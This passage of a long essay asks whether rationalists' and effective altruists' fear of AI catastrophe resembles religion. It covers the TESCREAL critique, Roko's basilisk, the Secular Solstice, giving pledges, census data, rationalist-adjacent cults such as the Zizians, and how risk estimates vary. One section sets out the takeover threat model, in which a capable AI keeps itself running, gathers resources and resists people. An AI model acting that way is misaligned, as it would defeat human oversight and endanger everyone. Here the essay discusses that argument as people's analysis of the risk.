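5. Billionaires who share parts of the vision have put tens of billions of dollars into these movements, and that money has driven much of the race to build AGI.

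Gebru and Torres also argue that the old prejudices survived. Torres cites a racist email about intelligence that Bostrom sent to the extropians' mailing list. Bostrom later apologised, but not fully enough for Torres. He has also listed, among possible existential risks, that less intellectually gifted people will have more children until the species becomes "less brainy but more fertile". On its page introducing the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR adds that the movement to build AGI uses the language of safety to avoid accountability for the harm it does to marginalised groups.

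Parts of this history are well documented. The transhumanist mailing lists existed, and Yudkowsky's community traces itself to one of them. Torres's account of effective altruism is weaker. Torres describes the movement as what happened when rationalists turned to ethics, but Peter Singer influenced its founders far more than anyone on the extropians' list did.

Researchers still use the thesis. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, draws on it to explain why work on AI safety pays so little attention to racism. Silva reports that only eight of 2,182 safety papers at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 mentioned race in the title or abstract. This count supports the complaint about neglect but doesn't establish the cause. Someone who studies how to detect deception in a language model may leave out race because it is outside her topic, as climate change is.

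The pairing of utopia and apocalypse is the only part of the thesis that bears on whether the fear of AI is religious. The parts about eugenics and billionaire funding don't, because eugenics was a political programme and billionaires have funded many things that aren't religions.

### The replies

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan grants that the acronym can help confused outsiders. Republicans and Democrats, Brennan writes, would look much alike to a medieval peasant, since both believe in elections and in the right to criticise rulers. In Silicon Valley, Yudkowsky and Andreessen are alike in the same way, since both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely decide the future. But people can share premises without sharing a creed, and Brennan thinks Torres rarely distinguishes the two. An effective altruist, for example, may be convinced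 that AI is dangerous without wanting to live for ever or settle other galaxies.

Torres has since accepted part of this, and doesn't count effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals. This correction is reasonable, but it excludes many of the people the acronym seems to cover.

Others object to the argument from ancestry. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* points out that the philosopher John Rawls supported eugenics, and nobody thinks this discredits every idea descended from his. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the fear of AI because of Julian Huxley, but a weaker one to Gebru and Torres's claim that the prejudices are still there, which has to be judged by how people in these movements talk and act now.

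The forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* criticizes attacks on "millenarian" thinking, arguing that they echo theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. In one such dispute, Karl Löwith argued in the 1940s that the modern faith in progress was Christian hope with God removed. Hans Blumenberg answered that modern people had inherited the old questions and supplied new answers. Geraci takes something like Löwith's side when he traces the salvation people expect from technology to Christian theology in a later book, excerpted in ThePrint's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*. He may well be right, but a belief with Christian origins isn't necessarily religious, just as we don't usually consider surgery religious even though modern hospitals have roots in Christian charity.

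The thesis is odd because Torres's own expectations about AI closely resemble those of the people they criticise. In 2026 Torres told Religion News Service (*Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*) that even the best outcome of the race to AGI would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Brennan notes that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research. Unless Torres also has an apocalyptic religion, a person can expect AI to end humanity without having one.

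### Five parallels

The parallel critics mention most often is the belief that the end is near, and the parallel is real. Brennan writes that people who worry about AI generally expect it to become dangerous very soon, and when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic he spoke of the end of this decade. But campaigners against nuclear weapons in 1983 also thought everyone might die within a few years, and they had good reasons.

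May compares Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, with the evangelist Billy Graham, who predicted in 1951 that the world would end within two years. May finds Graham's forecast reasonable for the Cold War but thinks his faith also shaped it, and suspects that Kokotajlo's community shaped his forecast. This is plausible, because people pick up their sense of what is likely from their friends, but it would apply equally to an engineer whose colleagues all think the danger is nonsense.

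Rationalists write that a superintelligence could outthink all of humanity and rebuild the planet. That power is godlike, but they don't describe a being that deserves worship. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the AI would neither love nor hate people, who are made of atoms it could use for something else. Believers obey God because they think he is good as well as powerful. A misaligned AI has no moral authority, and in that respect is closer to an asteroid. Critics have a better point about its power. Someone who assumes that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle has borrowed an idea from theology, or at least hasn't shown how the AI would do without factories, experiments and time.

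Immortality is the closest parallel. Many leading rationalists hope that technology will end ageing, and Brennan calls Yudkowsky "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have met. Torres quotes his answer to a question about how many people may die to prevent AGI. He said that enough people should survive to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He still hopes for what technology could bring, and that hope affects what he thinks is worth saving. But in the Book of Revelation the end of the world brings eternal life to the faithful, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the end of the world would destroy the chance of a very long life. The ordinary rationalist's hope also seems modest, since few LessWrong respondents have signed up for cryonics.

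Rationalists don't have an elect in the religious sense of people whom God will spare from the apocalypse. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, including rationalists. Some rationalists do feel a special responsibility, though. Torres quotes several who talk about saving the world, and it must be flattering for people who are good at mathematics to think that humanity's survival depends on them. Doctors can also feel specially responsible during an epidemic, and they are sometimes right.

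Yudkowsky resembles a founding prophet. Sam Altman has credited him with getting many people interested in AGI and with influencing the decision to start OpenAI, so his warnings helped to create one of the companies he wants to stop. But the central idea doesn't depend on him. The British statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, fourteen years before Yudkowsky was born. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, also thinks that machines may replace us as the dominant intelligence. Without Yudkowsky's writing, some people would still have come to fear AI catastrophe, though probably fewer of them and later.

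### Roko's basilisk

Critics who want a rationalist hell usually point to a post that a user called Roko put on LessWrong in July 2010. The reasoning is strange enough to need spelling out:

1. Suppose people will one day build a benevolent superintelligence that prevents a vast amount of suffering.
2. The earlier it exists, the more suffering it prevents, so it would want people in the past to have hurried.
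3. It can't change the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do. If they expect it to punish anyone who knew about it and didn't help, some of them may help out of fear.
4. So it might make exact copies of those who didn't help, and torture the copies. Someone who believes that an exact copy of her would be her has a reason to be afraid.

The argument is called a "basilisk" after the science fiction term for an image or idea that harms whoever takes it in. People who have never heard the argument are safe, because a threat they don't know about can't influence them. It resembles Pascal's wager, except that Pascal's God would punish even people who had never heard of the wager.

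The argument has an obvious flaw. Once the AI exists, people in 2010 have already helped or not helped, and torturing copies of them gains it nothing. It would carry out the threat only if it kept to policies that people could have predicted in advance. Some theories of rational choice that Yudkowsky and others have studied do recommend keeping to such policies, which is how two players who understand each other's reasoning can cooperate without communicating. But according to the LessWrong wiki's entry, *Roko's basilisk*, this doesn't mean that threats work between such players. Blackmail would also require a great deal of shared information and trust between the person and the AI, and they have neither. If the person ignores such threats, the AI has no reason to make them.

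Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. The anthropologist Beth Singler quotes the announcement of the ban in *dont read this post* (2016). The announcement said that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if the ideas in it were false, "which is hopefully the case". That wording left open the possibility that they were true. Yudkowsky later explained that he had been angry because someone who thinks he has found a harmful idea shouldn't publish it. RationalWiki's entry, *Roko's basilisk*, quotes him giving Roko's idea a probability of about zero.

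A few people were frightened. Roko wrote that somebody at Yudkowsky's institute had had terrible nightmares about the idea. In the discussion *Out of curiosity, what is the fraction of LW posters that believes*, the person who started RationalWiki's article recalls emails from LessWrong readers who were obsessed with the basilisk even though they knew it was silly, and who couldn't talk about it on the forum. The emails stopped once the article was up. Another post, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, calls the belief that the idea ever had a hold on the community "mythology" and puts much of the blame on the ban, because it kept members from saying what they thought. Outsiders naturally took the ban as a sign of belief, since someone who thought that hearing the argument put people in danger would ban it too.

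Singler's paper *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats the episode as implicit religion. Edward Bailey, the Anglican priest who developed the term, meant commitments that organise people's lives as a religion would, though they don't think of them as religious. Singler examines the contrast between a community that mocks religion and an argument that follows an old religious pattern, and how some readers reacted to that argument. Her case doesn't require many of them to have believed it. It shows that clever atheists can frighten themselves with a version of hell. But Bailey's concept is so broad that he looked for implicit religion in an English pub, so her case doesn't show that the community is a religion.

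Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, goes much further in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an extract from his book *Tech Agnostic*. He ranks the basilisk above an actual AI church as an attempt to build a community of belief around fear of a machine god. But the basilisk has no meetings or members, and the community's leader tried to stop people from hearing about it. Retellings also tend to misdate the post, which Epstein puts in 2011 and May in 2014.

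### A catastrophe that people can prevent

More serious objections to the comparison with a religious apocalypse concern how rationalists think the disaster would happen, how sure they are, and what they do about it.

Rationalists and effective altruists who expect an AI catastrophe explain how it could happen. Companies train AI systems by adjusting them until they perform well, which doesn't let anyone choose exactly what the systems will aim at. Whatever a system aims at, it will usually do better if it keeps running and gains more resources, a claim known as **instrumental convergence**. A system much more capable than people, with aims they disliked, would therefore resist them and probably win. Each step may be wrong, and philosophers challenge them one at a time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines one step and points out that if the leading arguments for AI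 risk fail, the case for prioritizing it over poverty or climate change weakens too. Someone who expects the end because scripture foretells it doesn't rely on a chain of steps like this.

But having a mechanism doesn't make a forecast scientific. Climate scientists can measure how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes and compare their old models with the temperatures that followed, but nobody can measure how much danger a given increase in intelligence creates. Preachers have also offered mechanisms. May recalls American evangelicals who predicted that nuclear war, which was possible, would end the world before Christ returned.

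Most rationalists and effective altruists also state probabilities. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten. Evan Hubinger's figure for the next decade is above 10%, but he may still think humanity is more likely to survive. Christians, by contrast, would probably not accept a preacher who gave the Second Coming a one-in-ten chance. Yudkowsky is the exception, because he thinks extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Even his prediction is conditional, though, and he wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence that way.

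No one promises rationalists a rescue, either. They think a safe superintelligence could bring a wonderful future, and Torres is right that this hope matters to many of them. But they don't expect that future as a reward or think history is bound to lead there. If engineers fail to make superintelligence safe, they expect to die with everyone else.

Some religious believers, like rationalists, try to prevent the catastrophe they predict, so trying to prevent it distinguishes the two groups less clearly than it may seem to. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city has forty days left. They repent, and God spares it. The folklorist Daniel Wojcik uses the term "avertive apocalypticism" for the belief that a coming catastrophe can still be prevented, and finds it among Catholics who pray to hold back a punishment foretold in visions of the Virgin Mary. Believers who pray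 hope to change God's mind, whereas rationalists turn to measures such as a treaty that would make AI chips harder to get.

The table compares an early Christian apocalypse with a secular campaign and with the best-known optimist and pessimist about AI.

| | Book of Revelation | Nuclear disarmament | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present world may end soon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
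| Something superhuman ends it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The outcome is already settled | Yes | No | Nearly | No |
| The change brings endless life | Yes, for the faithful | No | Yes | Only if people first learn to control AI |
| People should try to stop it | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Believers fare better than others | Yes | No | No | No |

Yudkowsky agrees with the disarmers more often than with Revelation, while Kurzweil agrees more often with Revelation. The rows in this comparison concern the catastrophe itself. A critic could choose others, such as devotion to a founder's writings, and get a different result.

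### The people who expect to be saved

People who look forward to superhuman AI have supplied most of the openly religious language. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church called Way of the Future to worship a "Godhead" based on AI. He closed it in 2021 and gave its remaining money, over $172,000, to a civil rights fund. In 2023 he announced that he was starting it again with a couple of thousand people. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist whom Epstein interviewed, regards the resurrection of the dead and the singularity as the same thing. Ben Goertzel wrote in his cosmist manifesto that science would fulfil "most of the promises of religions". According to May, Altman once said that the most successful founders are trying to create "something closer to a religion", and that forming a company is the easiest way to do it.

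The theologian William Grassie, quoted by the religion-and-science centre CTNS in a discussion of Kurzweil, calls the singularity movement a secular religion with a messianic vision of the end times. That description fits Kurzweil quite well, since he takes hundreds of pills and supplements a day in the hope of living until the singularity.

Accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible, don't usually see their own beliefs as religious. In the spring of 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had cited Yudkowsky as an influence and whose family and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky insisted that only law could prevent extinction, and AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" the same day and posted a photograph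 of Charles Manson. Yet accelerationists have used language that probably sounds as much like scripture as anything a well-known pessimist has written. An early website for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI development without regulation, said its members had "no affinity for biological humans" and wished to preserve "the light of technocapital".

Epstein told Religion News Service that the two camps resemble sects or denominations, each sure that its view of AI justifies almost anything. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, considers the TESCREAL framework polemical and thinks it leaves out much of the history of AI. Brennan objects that it seems dishonest to treat the two camps' beliefs as the same, because Andreessen expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it to kill everyone or make them immortal.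 That is fair to Andreessen's forecasts, though his essays promise much more than the comparison with the internet suggests.

Even so, Brennan accepts part of the comparison, remarking that Lutherans most hate other kinds of Lutherans. Some of Brennan's friends work at Anthropic and care deeply about the world going well, while other people Brennan knows think the company is part of the danger. Brennan has regularly gone to parties where about half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity extinct.

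## Do their communities work like congregations or cults?

Rationalists meet to read a founding text, sing together in the dark every December, and observe a holiday honoring a man who may have prevented a nuclear war. Thousands of effective altruists have pledged to donate a tenth of their income. Some critics see these communities as congregations, which would give members company, songs and a sense of purpose while leaving them free to have other friends. Others see them as cults, or, in less loaded terms, **high-demand groups**, which would claim much of their members' time, loyalty and private life.

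### Readings, songs and a button

Every Tuesday at 6:30 p.m., people gather at Lighthaven, the rationalists' campus in Berkeley, to read and discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sequences. In *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (The New York Times, 2025), Cade Metz likens this to Bible study. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister who teaches theology, told him that religion is text, story and ritual, and that the rationalists have all of these. But a Jane Austen society has them too, so they aren't enough to make a group religious. It matters more whether readers may say that the text is wrong, and people have posted objections under Yudkowsky's essays since he first published them.

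The Secular Solstice looks much more like religion. Raymond Arnold, a web developer and former Catholic, held the first one in 2011 with 19 friends in a New York apartment lit by oil lamps, plasma balls and lightsabers. By December 2025, the Berkeley version had a live band, a 28-person Bayesian Choir and an audience of nearly 500, according to Religion News Service's *At Bay Area’s Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday*. The organisers gradually dimmed the chandeliers as the songs and speeches grew sadder, until Arnold told the audience, his voice breaking, that he didn't think they were going to make it. They then slowly raised the lights, and the songs grew defiant. Arnold, who now helps to run LessWrong and Lighthaven, has called himself a "village priest".

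*General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* is an account of a Berkeley Solstice by a Christian who lives in a rationalist group house and works at an AI safety office. The visitor recognised the format of a plain American Protestant service and complained about the small digs at religion. The more serious complaint was that the speakers, who have unusual power over what the community considers normal to believe, treated the danger from AI as common knowledge and gave no arguments for it. The visitor guessed that the median person in the room had a P(doom) of about 25%, which is far less gloomy than some of what was presented on stage.

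Someone who has organised Solstices in Boston replied that the event presupposes a worldview and doesn't argue for it. In the organiser's view, Christianity promises that everything will be all right, whereas the darkest part of the Solstice reminds people that nothing guarantees humanity's survival. The doctrines do differ, but that doesn't answer the complaint, because people who sing about a danger with their friends every year may find it harder to decide that they were wrong about it.

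The organisers do revise the service, though. They have corrected a song that falsely claimed the Church tortured Galileo, whereas hymnals are rarely revised for factual accuracy. After the 2025 event, Arnold wrote that pessimism about AI shouldn't be the main theme from now on, because he didn't think that would be healthy.

Some rationalists mark Petrov Day, September 26, with candles and readings. On that date in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. LessWrong has marked the day by giving selected users codes that would take down the site's front page and trusting them not to use the codes. In 2020, one user was tricked into entering his code by a message from a fake administrator account. The holiday suits people who worry about accidents with powerful technology, although a critic might point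 out that Petrov became a hero by disbelieving a warning of catastrophe.

### A tenth of one's income

Members of Giving What We Can promise at least 10% of their income, usually until they retire, to the charities they think do the most good. Someone who earns $60,000 would give $6,000 a year, which is enough to save a life about every 15 months at GiveWell's average cost per life saved. The 10% minimum matches the traditional religious tithe. Farmers in the Hebrew Bible were to give a tenth of their harvest, and many Orthodox Jews and Mormons still give a tenth of what they earn.

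When the philosopher Lara Buchak, a Christian, first heard of effective altruism, she assumed it was a Christian movement. Its members seemed to be following Jesus's advice to a rich man to sell his possessions and give to the poor. In her foreword to *Effective Altruism and Religion* (Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer, 2022), she recalls being surprised that many fellow Christians distrusted it. Some thought that counting lives saved per dollar left no room to love a neighbour as an individual. Others disliked the talk of living for ever and colonising planets because they saw it as a hope for salvation through human progress.

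Buchak thinks faith and effective altruism each demand "a singular focus", so followers of each can see the other as a rival. This is better evidence for the comparison than the number ten, because it concerns how much of a person's life the commitment takes up.

Other contributors to the book ask what effective altruism adds to duties they already have. David Manheim argues that Orthodox Jewish law has long dealt with hard questions about charity, and that effective altruists can inform its answers but not change the law itself. Dominic Roser thinks Christians should adopt many of the movement's ideas, but worries that effective altruists want to take control of the world, while Christians are supposed to leave a good deal to God. Jakub Synowiec extends "love your neighbour" to everyone now alive, but not to people in the far future, because we lack the knowledge and power to treat them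 as neighbours.

A believer can give effectively out of religious duty and still reject longtermism. Christian, Jewish and Buddhist effective altruists have their own groups, but these are small. In one survey of the movement, 86% of respondents called themselves non-religious, agnostic or atheist.

The pledge differs from a tithe in where the money goes. A tithe often pays for the congregation's own building and clergy. A pledger can send the whole tenth to a malaria charity with no connection to effective altruism. Some pledgers do support the movement's own organisations, but the pledge doesn't require it, whereas a cult leader probably would.

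Rationalists as a whole give far less than a tenth of their income. Among the roughly 300 people who answered the donation question in the 2023 LessWrong census, the median donation over the past year was $100, and a quarter gave $2,000 or more. The median income was $60,000.

### What the census shows

The same census has the best figures on how many rationalists take part in these customs.

| LessWrong census, 2023 | Share of those who answered |
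|---|---|
| Had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 38.2% |
| Never went to meetups | 60.1% |
| Went to meetups regularly | 14.1% |
| Had ever attended a Secular Solstice | 17.8% |
| Had no other in-person contact with the community in everyday life | 73.0% |
| Had spent years in the Californian community | 5.7% |
| Atheist and not spiritual | 67.1% |

Most census respondents seem to use LessWrong as something to read. The median respondent spent ten minutes a day on it, and more than four in five had never been to a Solstice. Solstice attendance is probably even lower among ordinary readers, whom the census under-represents.

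But low attendance doesn't rule out a religion, since many Christians go to church only at Christmas. And 38.2% is a high share to have read a set of essays longer than most novels, probably higher than the share of churchgoers who have read the whole Bible.

Only about 6% of respondents were theists, although six in ten had grown up in theist families. Like Arnold, some of them may miss the customs but not God. When Screwtape, the organiser, asked respondents to name the most important community in their lives, 40 wrote in their family, 33 the rationalists, 16 effective altruism and 5 their church. So for a minority, the community fills a place that a church might have filled.

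### Life in Berkeley

The comparison to congregations or cults fits the Bay Area core much better than the wider readership. Only 27 census respondents had spent years in that core, too few to describe it, so the evidence about it comes from reporters and insiders.

Lightcone Infrastructure runs both LessWrong and Lighthaven, and its head refused to let The New York Times tour the campus. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who spent a summer there on a training programme, said such programmes were a more important way into AI safety than academia. She remembered a locked door with a sign reading "Eliezer Yudkowsky's Office", and said the whole place felt "mythic". Many rationalists in the area share houses, and some date one another. In the census, about 16% of respondents had been in a relationship with someone they met through the community.

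A reader in Ohio who loses interest in LessWrong can stop reading it, but someone in Berkeley who falls out with the community might lose a landlord, a partner and a professional network in the same month. People in a small university town can be in the same position, so this doesn't make the community a cult. But it does make leaving hard, and the members who would struggle most to leave are the easiest to mistreat.

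### Ten interviews about groups that went wrong

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2025, is the most detailed account of how groups on the edge of the rationalist community can go wrong. Brennan, an insider, interviewed ten people who had been associated with various such groups and also spoke to people who remembered the community's early years. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless, and calls the bad ones "dysfunctional" to avoid arguing about what a cult is. Three of the groups get most of the attention.

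Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its leader, Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist, based his worldview partly on a role-playing game, *Mage: The Ascension*. He taught that people act from hidden selfish motives, and he picked apart any outsider's choice until he found one. One former member thought this did more harm than the coerced drug-taking or the sexual boundary violations, because it took so long to trust anyone again. Another was stuck in a dead-end job until Dill put him in charge of building the camp and he found that he could manage a dozen people.

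No single person was to blame for what went wrong at Leverage Research, an independent research organisation. Its researchers tried to develop a complete theory of psychology and practised on one another. In "belief reporting", a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what she "really" believed. If she reported that she didn't love her partner, she might end the relationship, even if she was only annoyed with him that day. Later, some researchers came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. By the end, people had to work around one another's beliefs about demons to decide whose turn it was to fetch the groceries, and rival factions used occult rituals against each other.

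The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists. Outsiders named them after Ziz LaSota, whose blog many of them read. Police have linked them to six violent deaths. Brennan found no former members to interview and admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative.

### Promises, ideas and ten-hour conversations

Brennan begins the explanation with the Sequences. They seem to promise an art of thinking better that lets whoever learns it solve their own problems and join the few people who will shape humanity's future. No set of essays could keep that promise, and newcomers who move to Berkeley because of it find ordinary people and advice they could have got from a statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Some of these newcomers are ill, poor or estranged from their families, and they keep looking for someone who will fulfil the promise.

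Many academics who study abusive groups think these groups control members through threats, isolation or lack of sleep, and use beliefs as an excuse. Most of the interviewees disagreed and thought the beliefs themselves caused the harm, because members took them literally and acted on them. These members were combining two rationalist virtues, "taking ideas seriously" and "agency", which means pursuing your goals even when that requires breaking the usual rules.

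The Zizians are the extreme case. Brennan attributes their violence to an obscure version of decision theory in which one should always escalate when threatened. As with Roko's basilisk, threatening someone who is known to ignore threats has little point, which is why governments announce that they don't pay ransoms. But a landlord collecting rent or an officer pulling over a car doesn't know about the Zizians' policy, so it can't deter them, and escalating can only turn the dispute into a fight.

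Consequentialism made some of these arguments harder to resist. Dill persuaded people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that were true, curing him would justify almost any amount of their time, money or affection. The same reasoning applies to AI. Someone who believes that humanity will soon die out, and that her own procrastination keeps her from helping, may submit to nearly anything that might fix her. Yudkowsky meant his "ethical injunctions" for this situation, and Brennan suggests that rationalists should talk about them more.

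Isolation cut members off from people who might have objected. When a follower complained about Dill, Dill asked several others what they thought and sent the one who agreed with him to talk to the complainer. At Leverage, the isolation was mostly accidental. Researchers lived together to save money, dated one another, and got their meals, transport and therapy through work. Research groups also kept secrets from one another, so the healthier groups couldn't see what was happening in the others.

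The most original part of the study was asking people what they did all day. Members of the bad groups remembered constant talk about psychology, much of it about one another. One described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed that you meant to let down your comrades. People from Benton House, an early and intense group house that turned out well, remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and scrambling roughly thirty eggs in a wok.

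Brennan concludes that groups stay saner when they have a task that can visibly fail. Even within Leverage, the people launching a cryptocurrency did better than those who spent their days examining one another's minds. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops, also worked on psychology, but it mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped any technique that didn't help.

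### Why the groups keep forming

None of these groups needed Yudkowsky to lead it, and Brennan finds that he shows little interest in running a cult. He has kept out of community-building since the first group house, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and discourages social isolation. He rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. Several interviewees still thought that the Sequences provide the raw material for a cult. Other people can use that material even if Yudkowsky doesn't want followers.

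In 2022 Brennan suggested another reason, borrowed from the British sociologist Colin Campbell. In the early 1970s Campbell noticed that individual cults tend to be small and short-lived, while the surroundings they come from last. He called these surroundings the **cultic milieu**, a loose collection of people who distrust official knowledge and pass easily from one rejected idea to another, such as from astrology to UFOs.

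Brennan thinks the rationalist community doesn't belong to that world, because rationalists read economists and historians, not ufologists. But it attracts the same kind of people, who distrust authority, want to work things out alone and enjoy knowing what others don't. That would explain why some rationalists end up believing in chakras or demons, or turn to traditional Catholicism or the far right, despite their training in how to think. It would also explain some of their successes, since the people who took AI or the Covid pandemic seriously before most experts did had to be willing to ignore official opinion.

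Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage, told Brennan that rationalists do hand their thinking over to others, "but not to the typical authorities". If she and Campbell are right, better essays wouldn't prevent such groups, because the same people would still arrive wanting the same thing. If the trouble instead comes from the promises in the Sequences, more modest promises might help. The interviews fit both explanations.

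### The Zizians in court

Two of the six people who died were Zizians. In November 2022, according to prosecutors, members attacked their California landlord, Curtis Lind, and one member died in the attack. On New Year's Eve somebody shot and killed Rita and Richard Zajko, the parents of another member, at home in Pennsylvania. Lind, the main witness against his alleged attackers, was killed in January 2025. Three days later David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a Zizian, died in a shootout in Vermont.

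In February 2026 seven members were in jail and no case had gone to trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. The cases have moved slowly since:

- In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers questioned the official account of the shootout in July, as Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*, reported. In late September the judge held the first hearing in more than a year, complained about how slowly the two sides were sharing evidence, and set another for November 23, according to Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*.
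- In Pennsylvania, prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko in June with murdering her parents, and said she hadn't acted alone. She denies it and has suggested that her father killed her mother and then himself, according to Ramer (2026), in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*.
- In California, two members were awaiting trial over the 2022 attack and a third person faced a charge of killing Lind, as of Associated Press' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026), published in January.
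- In Maryland, the state suspended its firearms case against LaSota in August. She still faces a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive, which she denies, and on November 12 she insisted on representing herself. Prosecutors haven't charged her with any of the killings, according to Ngo, in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*.

These cases matter for Brennan's explanation because it assumes that Zizians did what the police believe they did. A trial might show that some of the violence had more ordinary causes, such as panic or a wish to silence a witness. Maximilian Snyder, who is accused of killing Lind, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. Brennan takes this as a sign that ideas alone can lead to murder, but it could also mean that a troubled man found a blog that suited him.

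### How common is this?

One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Brennan can't rule this out, because the study has no comparison group. A fair test would compare how common abusive groups are among rationalists and among other young people in the Bay Area who live and work together, in start-ups, meditation centres and other Burning Man camps.

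Even the four killings that prosecutors attribute to Zizians are hard to interpret. If there are 10,000 rationalists in America, we would expect them to commit about six homicides in a decade at the national rate of roughly six per 100,000 people a year. If there are only 2,000, we would expect about one. Well-off graduates commit far fewer murders than average, so four is probably a high number. But all four involve one small group, and we can infer little from one group about how often such groups arise.

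Hindsight may also have shaped the interviews. People whose group ended in disaster will probably remember the terrible conversations more than people whose group ended well. The interviewees included Brennan's exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. These relationships produced frank answers that an outside reporter might not have got, but they could also have made Brennan kinder to the community as a whole, which the article calls "remarkably functional".

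Defenders point out that rationalists disowned these groups, and the break with the Zizians came early. In November 2019, more than five years before the shootout in Vermont, police arrested LaSota and three others for blockading a retreat where the Center for Applied Rationality was holding an event. Since they were already protesting against the rationalist community, it is hard to hold that community responsible for them.

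Leverage is a less comfortable example. Effective altruists held their first international summit in 2013 at the Oakland house where Leverage's staff lived and worked, according to The New York Times. When other rationalists later turned against Leverage, its researchers had to defend their employer at parties, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have helped them. Brennan therefore advises rationalists with a friend in such a group to stay friends and talk about something other than the group.

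## Do they change their minds when the evidence or their critics go against them?

A dogmatic group and an open-minded one can hold the same belief but respond differently when somebody disagrees or a prediction fails. If rationalists and effective altruists treat AI catastrophe as dogma, they should give similar estimates of the danger, make forecasts that nothing could refute, and drive out people who object. If they treat it as an ordinary opinion about the future, their estimates should vary and change with events, some of their forecasts should turn out plainly wrong, and they should answer critics and occasionally be persuaded by them. Refusing to give up a belief is little evidence of dogmatism by itself, because people with good reasons for a belief also keep it when the objections are weak.

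### How much their estimates vary

In the 2023 LessWrong census, 493 people estimated the probability that humanity will reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. The median was 65%, which implies a 35% chance of catastrophe, and the middle half of respondents put that chance between 20% and 70%. The question covered every cause, including war and disease, and its heading suggested the opposite of what it asked, so some people probably gave the probability of catastrophe instead. Even so, people who read the same forum seem to disagree about whether such a catastrophe is unlikely or probable.

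Their leaders disagree too. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. That range is very wide for people who share a creed, but none of them answered below 5%, and many outsiders would.

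Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the risk below 0.01%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). As of March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus gave human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a 5% chance, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. Their forecast may be too low, because they would lose no points for being wrong if everyone died. Many AI researchers are closer to the effective altruists than to LeCun. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at everything.

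Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about the beliefs behind such numbers. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and others see it as an agent that may come to resist them. Yet 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The AI safety researchers agreed with one another more, and they rejected the claim that the risks are overstated far more firmly than the academics did. But there were only about ten of them, and most came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

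### What has changed

The EA Surveys from 2015 to 2024 record large shifts in which causes members favour. Ballan reports that ratings for most causes rose until about 2020. Since then, ratings for climate change, mental health, nuclear security and research on how to choose between causes have fallen to their lowest levels. Only those for AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily. If members were simply drawn to apocalypse, they would have little reason to lose interest in nuclear war.

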